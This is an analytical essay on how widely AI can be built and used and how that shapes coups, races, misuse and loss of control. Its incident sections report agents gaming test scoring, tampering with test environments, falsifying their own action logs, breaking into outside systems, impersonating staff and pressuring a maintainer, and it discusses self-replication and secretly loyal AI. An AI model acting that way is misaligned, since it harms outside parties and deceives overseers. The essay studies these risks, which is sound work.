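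Davidson and colleagues are concerned with the extreme outcome, in which a small group uses AI to take over a country. They identify three things that would make this easier:

- AI workers in the army or government that are openly loyal to one leader
- AI systems with secret loyalties that a company executive, an official or a foreign state has built into them
- exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or developing weapons

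Today even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and those people sometimes refuse. Obedient AI could remove that check. The first two dangers arise only if governments deploy AI widely, but exclusive access could be dangerous even if they don't.

Forethought expects fewer projects to have access to the most advanced AI, and fewer people within each project. Rising costs, a runaway lead for the first company to automate its research, or a government takeover could reduce the number of projects at the frontier. Inside a project, managers may restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few people, and once AI does the research, they no longer need to give hundreds of researchers access. Chief executives and heads of state might still insist on unrestricted use. Outsiders might not know, because companies don't have to disclose what their internal models can do.

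A count of companies is one whether 3,000 employees or only five executives can use a company's best internal model. But 3,000 employees can notice a dangerous use of the model and object, while five executives have far more freedom to act in secret. Measuring concentration therefore requires counting the people or independent groups who can use the best internal model, not the best released one.

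The delay before a model's release is a rough measure of how exclusive access is. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when Forethought published its report the following April. A four-month delay puts insiders four months ahead at ordinary rates of progress, but would put them the equivalent of three years ahead in Davidson's faster scenario.

By late 2026 the gap between internal and public models was a practical concern. Ya Libnan repeated reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the White House said that recent discoveries of this kind posed no immediate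 and widespread threat. Still, a private company had made a discovery of obvious military interest with a model outsiders couldn't use. Keeping such a model private lowers the risk of misuse, but it also creates the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

The evidence that the number of frontier projects will fall is mixed. Forethought concedes that more than twenty groups trained very expensive models after 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and that cheap catch-up, theft and rising profits could all bring in more projects. But it considers these reasons weaker than the pressures towards concentration. Since then, the five best-equipped American companies have all stayed in the race and Chinese developers have remained within months of them, so the predicted fall hasn't clearly begun. The argument about narrowing within projects doesn't depend on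 there being fewer projects.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raised a separate criticism, about who would end up in charge. If AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, the commenter noted, this would at least suggest that the AI was doing what it was told. But the commenter thought that person would have to trust the AI with so much power that the AI could easily keep it. On that view, it is wrong to treat takeover by people and takeover by AI as alternatives, since an attempt at one makes the other more likely.

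It is also unclear how much power a group could gain through superior planning and hacking without soldiers, police or robots to enforce its orders. The argument from exclusive access is strongest where a group can turn its lead into weapons or into influence over existing forces, but no case yet shows how quickly anyone could do this.

### When wider use helps

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share frontier systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one provider. Wider use of this kind can give courts, legislatures and auditors tools to detect and resist abuses of power. Public access to an older or weaker model helps much less, because a hundred million people might use a chatbot every day while five people use a system years ahead of it.

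Access through a developer's service also lasts only as long as both the developer and its government allow it. A parliament that relies on a company's model to investigate that company could lose access as soon as a dispute began. Foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of a government restriction. Buying from several companies helps if they are independent of each other, but the US government could order all the American ones to stop providing service.

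Wider use can even increase the danger of concentrated power. If a model has a secret loyalty, every ministry and army unit that adopts it adds to the power of whoever it is loyal to. They would count as separate users, although one person could direct all their systems. Forethought warns that outside auditors might miss such a loyalty because their AI is weaker than the developer's.

Downloaded weights protect users better against being cut off, but they lag even further behind developers' internal models than behind public ones. Users also need chips to run them. OpenAI's o1 model went from about 20% to about 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems when given more compute, and a developer's leaders can give themselves as much compute as they like.

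Another independent builder is the most durable remedy, because it can supply people the others cut off and has the expertise to examine their models. It also adds a competitor, and in Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a cautious public project could make the whole race safer, but a government that merged all frontier development into that project would create the single point of control that Forethought fears.

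Letting outsiders audit a company's best internal models avoids some of this conflict, since access for an audit doesn't make them competitors. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposals could fill this role if they had access to the internal models, enough compute to test them, and a way to report their findings to someone with the power to act. The White House accord requires an outside auditor but doesn't require the companies to publish the results. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could also end the auditor's access when it mattered most.

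## What loss of control depends on

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction. Bengio and colleagues limit the term to severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Unlike misuse, loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm, and it can begin with people who only wanted to finish a difficult task. Part of the risk depends on how many actors can build a dangerous system, and part on how many can run one.

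None of the 2026 incidents described below meets that strict definition, because people could still stop the agents once they noticed them. Some experts use the term more loosely. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The article also describes a United Nations panel's definition, in which loss of control means that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It helps to separate incidents, in which an agent takes harmful action its operator didn't intend, from losses of control, which are incidents that nobody can end at an acceptable cost.

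Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens. This depends on how much people use AI, so neither the number of people who can build it nor the number who can use it is a good measure of the risk.

### Three routes

A developer may train a system that it can't control. Each additional company with a model at the dangerous level is another chance for this to happen. Companies lower the chance when they take more care, for example by monitoring their training runs and isolating their tests.

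The risk that an operator may run a capable system with too much freedom grows with the number of operators and with how much work each of them leaves to unattended agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that it also depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. An agent with a cloud-computing account can do far more damage than a customer-service chatbot built on the same model. Some operators might even set a system loose on purpose, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes in loss of control. Few people would want to do this, but the chance that someone will rises with the number of operators.

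A system may also keep itself running on computers that nobody assigned to it, which requires a copy of its weights and some spare computing power. Someone still has to start the system, so this route mostly affects whether an incident that a developer or operator has already caused becomes a loss of control.

The total is then a sum over builders plus a sum over operators:

expected losses of control a year = Σ over builders (a × q) + Σ over operators (h × r × q)

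- a is the number of incidents a developer can expect in a year of training and testing its own models
- h is the number of autonomous runs an operator starts in a year
- r is the chance that one of those runs becomes an incident
- q is the chance that nobody can end the incident once it has begun

Each actor has its own values. A developer's runs of its own models belong only in the first sum, to avoid counting them twice. When the total is well below one, it approximates the chance of at least one loss of control that year, as in the misuse formula.

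### How the larger term can change

Suppose a new capability level appears first in closed models and later in open-weight ones. A published rate from Anthropic could guide a guess at r. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Those runs tested hacking skill, and ordinary work should go wrong less often, so the table uses an invented rate of one run in 100,000. The other inputs are also invented.

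| | Closed models only | After open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Builders at this level | 5 | 10 |
| Incidents from builders, at one each a year | 5 | 10 |
| Other operators | 50 | 10,000 |
| Autonomous runs, at 1,000 per operator | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Incidents from operators | 0.5 | 100 |

At first, builders cause ten times as many incidents as operators, but later they cause only a tenth as many. With 10 million runs, operators cause more incidents than builders if more than one run in a million goes wrong. Doubling the work each operator delegates to agents has the same effect as doubling the number of operators, so a headcount alone would miss changes in how much work operators delegate.

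The table counts all incidents equally, but some are harder to stop than others. By the time open-weight models catch up, the leading developers will be testing something better. If an incident with their newest model were 20 times as likely to become unstoppable, their ten incidents would count as much as 200 of the operators', and the builders' term would still be larger. But open weights also make the operators' incidents harder to stop, because no company can switch off a model that runs on someone else's machines. I don't think anyone can say yet which effect is stronger.

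### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 show which term has dominated so far, at least among cases that became public.

| Incident | Who trained the model | Who ran it | Publicly available? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mostly no: an internal research model did most of it | OpenAI isolated the model's weights and paused some training |
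| Access to three organisations' systems, April to July | Anthropic | Anthropic's tests, in an outside evaluator's environment | Opus 4.7 yes, Mythos 5 restricted, a prototype no | Anthropic suspended cyber tests and halted some training |
| Attacks during a test at AISI, July | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Not in the configuration tested | AISI stopped all the runs |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website, October | Google, according to the tester | Trajectory Labs | Yes, with the usual safeguards | Trajectory Labs suspended its tests |

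The break-in at Hugging Face was the largest. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, could attack software. Agents that should have worked separately began to exchange messages and reached the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the test's automatic scoring.

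OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. No outside user could have caused this incident, so it belongs in the builders' term. The causes also lay in how the developer trained and tested the model. Unauthorised communication and attempts to tamper with the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and training rewarded some of the tampering. The test included problems that may have had no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack.

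OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it didn't run the software on these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI linked it to one of its models on 20 July.

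OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models had entered the real systems of three organisations during exercises meant to be fictional, and that the models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. The earliest case was in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach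 Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training.

Responsibility is harder to assign here because Anthropic built the models and another organisation built the test environment. Irregular, a company that designs such tests, gives an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain. Anthropic thought it should fix the problems as if it alone were responsible. A count of operators should include the evaluator, although it is one of very few organisations with this kind of access.

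AISI's case is the best evidence on how the two terms interact. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier.

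The models behaved very differently, although the operator and the challenge were much the same throughout. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. The exact percentages are unreliable because the runs weren't fully independent: some agents used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. Still, the differences between models suggest that r depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. A careless developer can raise the risk for every operator who later gets its model.

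The operator's settings matter too. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in its test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service. This is the developer's own estimate, made after the event, but it shows why a rate from a permissive test can't be applied to ordinary use. At AISI's rate of 8%, the 50 approved organisations in the worked case would cause about 4,100 incidents a year instead of 0.5.

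The October incident fits the operators' term best. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, told agents never to stop or give up, then asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark run by Epoch AI, so about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for passwords and restricted records. They sent 36,411 requests in three hours, and some posed as staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that they got no private data.

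Trajectory Labs admitted that it should have asked Epoch AI for permission and added further protections. It said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released a week before the first incident, and that the model's normal safeguards were on. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI didn't verify this. If the account is true, an ordinary customer could probably have produced something similar with an insistent enough instruction.

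Most of the smaller cases trace back to developers. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a Gemini model that breached three companies in May after a faulty test set-up left it connected to the internet, and an OpenAI research agent that accessed an Australian government Medicare statistics portal in June. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, so an attempt to make a model safer may have added to the risk that comes from developers.

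Most of the serious public cases come from developers and the few organisations they trust with unrestricted versions of their models. AISI similarly warns that harm may come from agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### Who looks and who reports

That conclusion may largely reflect who was looking. Developers and government institutes keep detailed records of agents' actions, employ people to read them, and face questions if they stay silent. A small company whose agent probes a stranger's website may never find out. Even Anthropic took three months to discover its earliest case, and found it only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

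Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. An analyst therefore often can't tell whether a case involved an open-weight or a closed model, and the sum requires that information.

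If developers disclose half of their incidents and ordinary operators disclose one in a hundred, ten public cases from each group would mean 20 incidents at developers and 1,000 among operators. Nobody knows the real disclosure rates, but a difference like this would reverse the apparent ranking. The public record is much better evidence about the most serious cases involving new models than about the total number of incidents.

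Even the investigations of the known cases had limits. METR took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the period METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this worry affected some of its judgement calls. The records weren't entirely reliable either, because in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the log of their own actions.

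### Copies that keep running

All these incidents ended when people stopped the runs or the runs finished. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gained administrator access to many machines, but they were still part of tests that OpenAI could shut down. If a system maintained its own copies elsewhere, shutting down the test would not stop it, and q would rise sharply.

The published evaluations of self-replication are reassuring but old. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the separate steps of self-replication. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, both did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other steps. For example, the models of the time couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, researchers presented some files to a model as its own weights and code, and the model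 copied them to new servers. That shows the model would take this step when it was easy, but not that the copy could have paid for its computers, avoided discovery or kept running for weeks.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. The events of July weaken that conclusion. Hundreds of agents worked together for several days, and some continued work that others had begun. But they also got in each other's way, and they ran only on computers that people had provided. A new evaluation would have to test, in an isolated network, whether current agents can find computing power and survive attempts to remove them.

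Whether a model's weights are open or closed makes a large difference here. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's heavily guarded systems, while an open-weight model could download a copy of itself from a public site. Either would then need hardware to run on. Kimi K3's weights fill 35 H100s, so if 1% of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were idle and badly watched, they could hold at most about 4,600 copies, and fewer once working memory is included. A model with 35 billion weights fits on a gaming card and could run unnoticed in far more places, but it is much less capable.

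This route therefore depends on the best model with public weights, the hardware one copy needs, and the amount of suitable hardware whose owners wouldn't notice a copy running on it. Published data don't yet track this combination. As efficiency gains reduce the hardware each copy needs, a copy will be able to run unnoticed in more places, even if nobody builds another data centre.

### Does wider access help?

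Some people worry that more builders would mean more chances for a serious lapse. If each company had a one-in-ten chance of one in a given year, the formula used for misuse shows that going from five companies to 15 would raise the chance of at least one lapse from 41% to 79%. Competition may also make each company less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have large security teams and both failed to notice incidents for weeks or months, so it would be optimistic to expect better from a newcomer with a tenth of the money. The danger would be greater if developers handed more of their own research to agents.

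The argument is weaker when the additional builders are well behind the frontier. A company that trains a model below the dangerous level adds nothing to the first sum until it reaches that level or the model proves more dangerous than tests suggested.

Supporters of wider access reply that secrecy also causes accidents, since outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not disclose. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wants experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see what caused the behaviour. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. With open weights, any research group could attempt part of this work without an invitation.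 The group still couldn't test the effect of the training data unless the developer published that data too and someone paid for the training.

Access also helps defenders. Hugging Face's staff had to choose an AI model to help them respond to the July attack. Forrester, a consultancy, says they chose one mid-incident because they needed a tool that worked, and warns that organisations increasingly depend on safety controls and service restrictions that others operate. A victim whose provider blocks security work is badly placed to fight agents that have no such limits. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the attack, so many organisations will need to prepare even if the leading companies keep their models private.

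Both sides have a point, but scrutiny is a weaker reason to publish weights than it first appears. AISI and METR made their discoveries through special access to closed models. The model that did most of the damage in July had no outside users, so releasing older models would not have exposed its faults. And if researchers find a dangerous tendency in a closed model, the developer can retrain or withdraw the model, whereas copies of an open-weight model stay in use with the fault.

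In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If later systems become better at hiding what they do, outside testing will be most useful before a developer gives a new model wide freedom inside the company, which is months before any public release. A few dozen approved testers could do much of this testing without adding thousands of operators, but they would have to isolate their agents better than AISI and Trajectory Labs did.

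## How to write both quantities into a set of scenarios

Misuse, races, concentrated power and loss of control depend on different counts of actors. A scenario set that has to tell these risks apart therefore needs separate variables for building AI and for using it. A writer can add them in six steps:

1. List the risks that the scenarios have to tell apart.
2. For each risk, choose the count it depends on, with a unit and a capability level.
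3. Set a threshold for each count, so that readers can tell "few" from "many".
4. Combine the settings.
5. Strike out the combinations that can't occur.
6. Choose indicators that would show where the world is heading.

### Risks, counts and thresholds

Scenarios about misuse need a count of unsupervised users with access to AI above a fixed capability level, and scenarios about races need a count of companies near the moving frontier. Scenarios about concentrated power need the number of independent groups with access to the best internal models, and scenarios about loss of control need counts of both builders and operators.

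Few scenario sets need all of these. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the Government Office for Science, it assumed high capability and varied the other factors. A ministry that cares only about ransomware could likewise fix the number of builders and vary access.

In its scenario project, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) uses thresholds that anyone can check. It asks three separate yes-or-no questions about companies, states and access: whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether the public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.

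The compute threshold is the weakest of the three. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and, very roughly, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's closed Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the compute, so an open-weight model could become dangerous with far less than 10²⁷ operations. A threshold based on a test result avoids this problem.

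The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, judged by the length of task they can complete. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks 4.6 times as long. Scenarios with different speeds of progress should therefore state the gap in capability as well as in months.

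In the grid below, "few builders" means five or fewer companies have a model at least as good as the frontier six months earlier. "Wide use" means anyone can download a model at a given level of capability within a year of the first closed model at that level. Both thresholds are judgements. Five companies could plausibly negotiate a pause among themselves, and a year gives some of the slower defenders time to act. A writer with other policies in mind might choose different thresholds, and would need to check whether the conclusions change.

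### Why one combined index fails

In World A, three organisations can build advanced AI within six months of the frontier, and open weights follow after three months. In World B, twelve can, and open weights follow after 24 months. Suppose an index scores building and access from 1 (concentrated) to 5 (spread out), then averages the two scores.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for building | 2 | 4 |
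| Score for access | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3, "medium" | 3, "medium" |
| Chance of at least one misuse attack in two years | 83% | 11% |
| Chance that the race ends in disaster | 67% | 92% |

The misuse figures cover the two years after a closed model first reaches a dangerous level. They assume that each developer approves 50 different organisations, that 10,000 actors have the model once the weights are public, and that each actor has a 0.0001 chance of attacking per year. The race figures come from the simplest case of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the chance of disaster with n equal rivals is 1 − 1/n. These percentages are not forecasts, but the ranking doesn't depend on their exact values. World A needs faster security fixes, while World B needs an agreement between twelve organisations. A planner who saw only "medium" would prepare for both in the same way.

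Real scenario sets have this problem too. The Government Office for Science scores its five futures on a single axis for "distribution and model access", which covers the number of frontier developers, the price of AI and the gap between open and closed models. Transformation Economy scores 1. In that future, two US companies make the leading systems, open-weight models trail by around 18 months, and AI is affordable for most purposes. Take-Off scores 2, although a single public-private partnership controls the best American systems and the US government uses them before anyone else. The higher score is presumably because the public waits only around six months. But AI in Take-Off compresses decades of science into years, so six months there could be a larger gap in capability than 18 months in Transformation Economy. Anyone who used the axis to judge concentration of power would wrongly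 conclude that power is more concentrated in Transformation Economy than in Take-Off.

A careful reader can use the narratives published with the scores to tell the two quantities apart. Splitting the axis also has a precedent, since the same update separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

### Combinations to strike out

Splitting one axis into two doubles the number of combinations, so going from six two-setting factors to seven raises the total from 64 to 128. This is manageable because most combinations can be eliminated. The Government Office for Science cut 32 combinations to 13 for its first set of scenarios by testing each outcome against the others, and experts then voted for five. CFG started with nine yes-or-no factors, or 512 combinations, and removed inconsistent pairs and triplets.

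The two diffusion variables limit each other in three ways:

- At a given capability level, there can't be fewer users than builders, because anyone who can train a model can also run it.
- Open weights can't follow within three months unless a developer that close to the frontier publishes its model, or someone leaks or steals one. World A therefore needs a publisher among its three builders, and the scenario should name it.
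- Many builders with no published weights is possible but needs a cause. For World B to have even a 50% chance of lasting two years, each of the twelve organisations must have less than a 3% chance of publishing in any year. Strict laws might achieve that, but commercial caution alone probably wouldn't.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. CFG excludes futures in which one developer is a year ahead, the American lead over China is narrow and no treaty exists. Its definitions conflict if the leading developer is American. But in explaining the rule, CFG describes the narrow lead as at least a year, which would remove the conflict. Checking each rule against the written definitions would catch this kind of mistake.

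Writers should also avoid dropping a combination merely because it is less interesting. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because it considered the misuse cases more relevant to policy, though it said the omitted futures weren't unlikely. That is reasonable if the aim is to illustrate dangers, but the resulting set can't help decide whether to restrict open weights, because every future in it with powerful open-weight models also has large-scale misuse.

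### The grid

Scenario work often uses two-by-two grids, but they usually include only one kind of diffusion. OECD (2024) crossed safety and responsibility with inclusion and access, which mainly concerns use. CFG plots its five finished scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of development, which concerns building. The grid here includes both building and use.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
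|---|---|---|
| Few builders | Main danger: concentrated power | Main danger: misuse (World A) |
| Many builders | Main danger: a race (World B) | Main dangers: misuse and careless operators |

**Few builders, narrow use.** Frontier training runs become too expensive for most companies, and after a serious cyberattack the two or three that can still afford them keep their weights private. Take-Off is an extreme version, in which America's allies get limited access several months after its government does and the public waits even longer. An agreement to slow down is easiest to reach in this cell, and misuse is rare unless someone steals a model. But outsiders have no comparable models to help them check what the insiders are doing.

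**Few builders, wide use.** One of the few builders publishes its weights, perhaps to win customers abroad or because its government wants other countries to depend on its technology. Dangerous capabilities reach the public within months. Users can run the models they already have, but they rely on one or two publishers for new ones.

In the **many builders, narrow use** scenario, training becomes much cheaper, and governments that have lost access to foreign models pay for their own. Each forbids publication of its models for security reasons. A slowdown requires a dozen parties to agree, and each additional builder adds another place where a test can go wrong. Misuse stays low only while all the builders keep their weights secure.

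The government scenario Open Frontier combines many builders with wide use. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, progress slows after 2028, and businesses switch to open-weight models that are cheaper than closed ones and nearly as good. Power is more dispersed than in the other combinations, and no single company or country can cut off everyone's access. But attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems. Low prices may make the race between developers less intense, because finishing first earns less.

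Many builders with narrow use is the least stable combination, because any one builder can end it by publishing or losing its weights. If each of twelve builders has a 5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is 46%, compared with 14% for three builders. Few builders with wide use is also fragile, since it may depend on a single publisher, but it ends more slowly. If that publisher stops, everyone keeps the weights already released, and the lag grows by only one day per day.

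### How a scenario may move between cells

The links between building and using can be written as rules about which moves are possible and how long they take:

- Publication or a leak turns narrow use into wide use within days. At a fixed capability level, the change is permanent.
- Use can become narrow again only for newer models. If all publishers stopped when the lag was three months, it would take another nine months to pass the one-year cut.
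- Few builders take a year or more to become many. Restricting access may lower their number first and raise it only years later.
- Many builders can become few within months if the followers rent their chips or depend on another company's base models.
- A world with few builders and narrow use normally passes through one of the neighbouring cells before it has many builders and wide use, because publishing takes days and building takes years.

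Some causes change both variables at once. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described one in late November. The US had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. American developers had also improved their defences against distillation. Together, these might increase the Chinese lag from between three and six months to as much as nine. Chinese companies publish the best open weights, so the same shock would both reduce the number of builders near the frontier and make users wait longer for open models. A set of scenarios that varied the two independently would leave out this connection.

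### Late 2026 in the grid

Use counts as wide because all the published lags are shorter than the one-year cut. Raschka's comparison gives the shortest, about three months for general ability, and Epoch AI's gives the longest, seven months for cyber skills. With a six-month cut, use would be wide for general ability but narrow for cyberattacks.

The number of builders is much closer to the line. By Epoch AI's scores, at least four companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had released a model by the end of May 2026 that was as good as the frontier six months earlier. The count is at least two for a distance of three months, at least six for nine months (adding Moonshot and Alibaba) and at least eight for a year (adding Z.ai and SpaceXAI). Z.ai missed the nine-month group by 0.06 points, far less than the uncertainty in any of the scores.

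By early December the six-month count was probably higher. Moonshot was well within six months in Raschka's comparison. Amazon was 177 days behind, about six days inside the limit. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all ranked above Moonshot on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, according to Tom's Hardware. That makes at least six companies, one more than the cutoff, but the count mixes two indices and could fall back to five within a week.

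The best placement is therefore wide use, on the line between few and many builders. It changes with the capability level and the unit:

| What the analyst counts | Able to build | Able to use | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, at the level of GPT-5 (August 2025) | At least 6 by May 2026 | Anyone with the hardware, since April 2026 at the latest | Many builders, wide use |
| Companies within six months of the frontier | At least 4 in May, about 6 in December | Anyone with the hardware, after 3 to 7 months | Wide use, on the line between few and many |
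| States within six months of the frontier | 1 in May, 2 in December | The same | Few builders, wide use |
| Companies whose models can take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network | 1 demonstrated | Users whom OpenAI approves | Few builders, narrow use so far |

The same year fits three of the four cells. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in November, so France might become a third state. But Mistral promotes the model largely for finance, which is little evidence of its general level. The bottom row is provisional because other developers may have equally capable models that AISI hasn't reported on, and because OpenAI released the first model to pass the test only in September. If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model before September 2027, use at that level will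 also count as wide.

### Indicators to watch

An indicator is useful only if it has a current reading and a value that would change the plan.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Change to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Companies within six months of the frontier | About 6 | Fewer than 4, or more than 8 |
| Compute of the fifth-largest US developer, as a share of the largest | 35% at the end of 2025 | Below 10%, where followers would struggle to keep up |
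| Companies within six months of the frontier that publish weights | At least 2 (Moonshot and Amazon) | None, after which the open-weight lag would grow |
| Open-weight lag | 3 to 4 months in general, 6 to 7 in cyber | More than 12 months |
| Terms of access to the best closed models | General ability on public sale, fewer safeguards for verified organisations | Limits on general ability too |
| Laws on publishing weights | No US ban | A ban in the United States or China |
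| Delay between internal use and release | No regular public figure | Any sustained increase |

The compute share could change quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, while SpaceXAI has begun renting some of its capacity to competitors.

Terms of access need more detail than a yes or no. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos, which has fewer cyber and biology safeguards, is available only to verified organisations. On the legal indicator, Mozilla noted in September that Washington had recently considered and rejected a ban on open weights. A ban would bind American publishers such as Amazon but not Moonshot, so its effect on the lag might be small.

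The delay between internal use and release matters most for concentration of power, and outsiders know least about it. A scenario writer can't estimate this delay from the open-weight lag, because that lag shrinks when developers hold back their best models.

### A checklist for someone else's measure

Five errors account for much of the confusion in published measures of diffusion. Each leaves a sign that a reader can look for.

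- **The unit is missing.** The text refers to "actors" or "players", or one list contains both OpenAI and China. Try replacing the word with "companies" and then with "states". For late 2026, the count near the frontier falls from about six to two, so a claim that "few actors" can build may be true of one unit and false of the other.

- **Uptake stands in for ability.** The measure is a share of people or firms, and it can rise when nobody has gained access. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) calls such a share "AI diffusion". It was 16.3% worldwide in late 2025, and South Korea's rose from 25.9% to 30.7% between the two halves of that year. Microsoft credits better performance in Korean, which did make the models more useful, but also government policy and a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli.

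- **A release date stands in for capacity to build.** The number of builders jumps when a company publishes weights, or drops when it keeps a model private. An index of open releases would miss Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in November through an interface only. A new release also doesn't prove that its developer can still train a model from scratch. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The August release therefore can't show whether Z.ai had enough chips for another base model.

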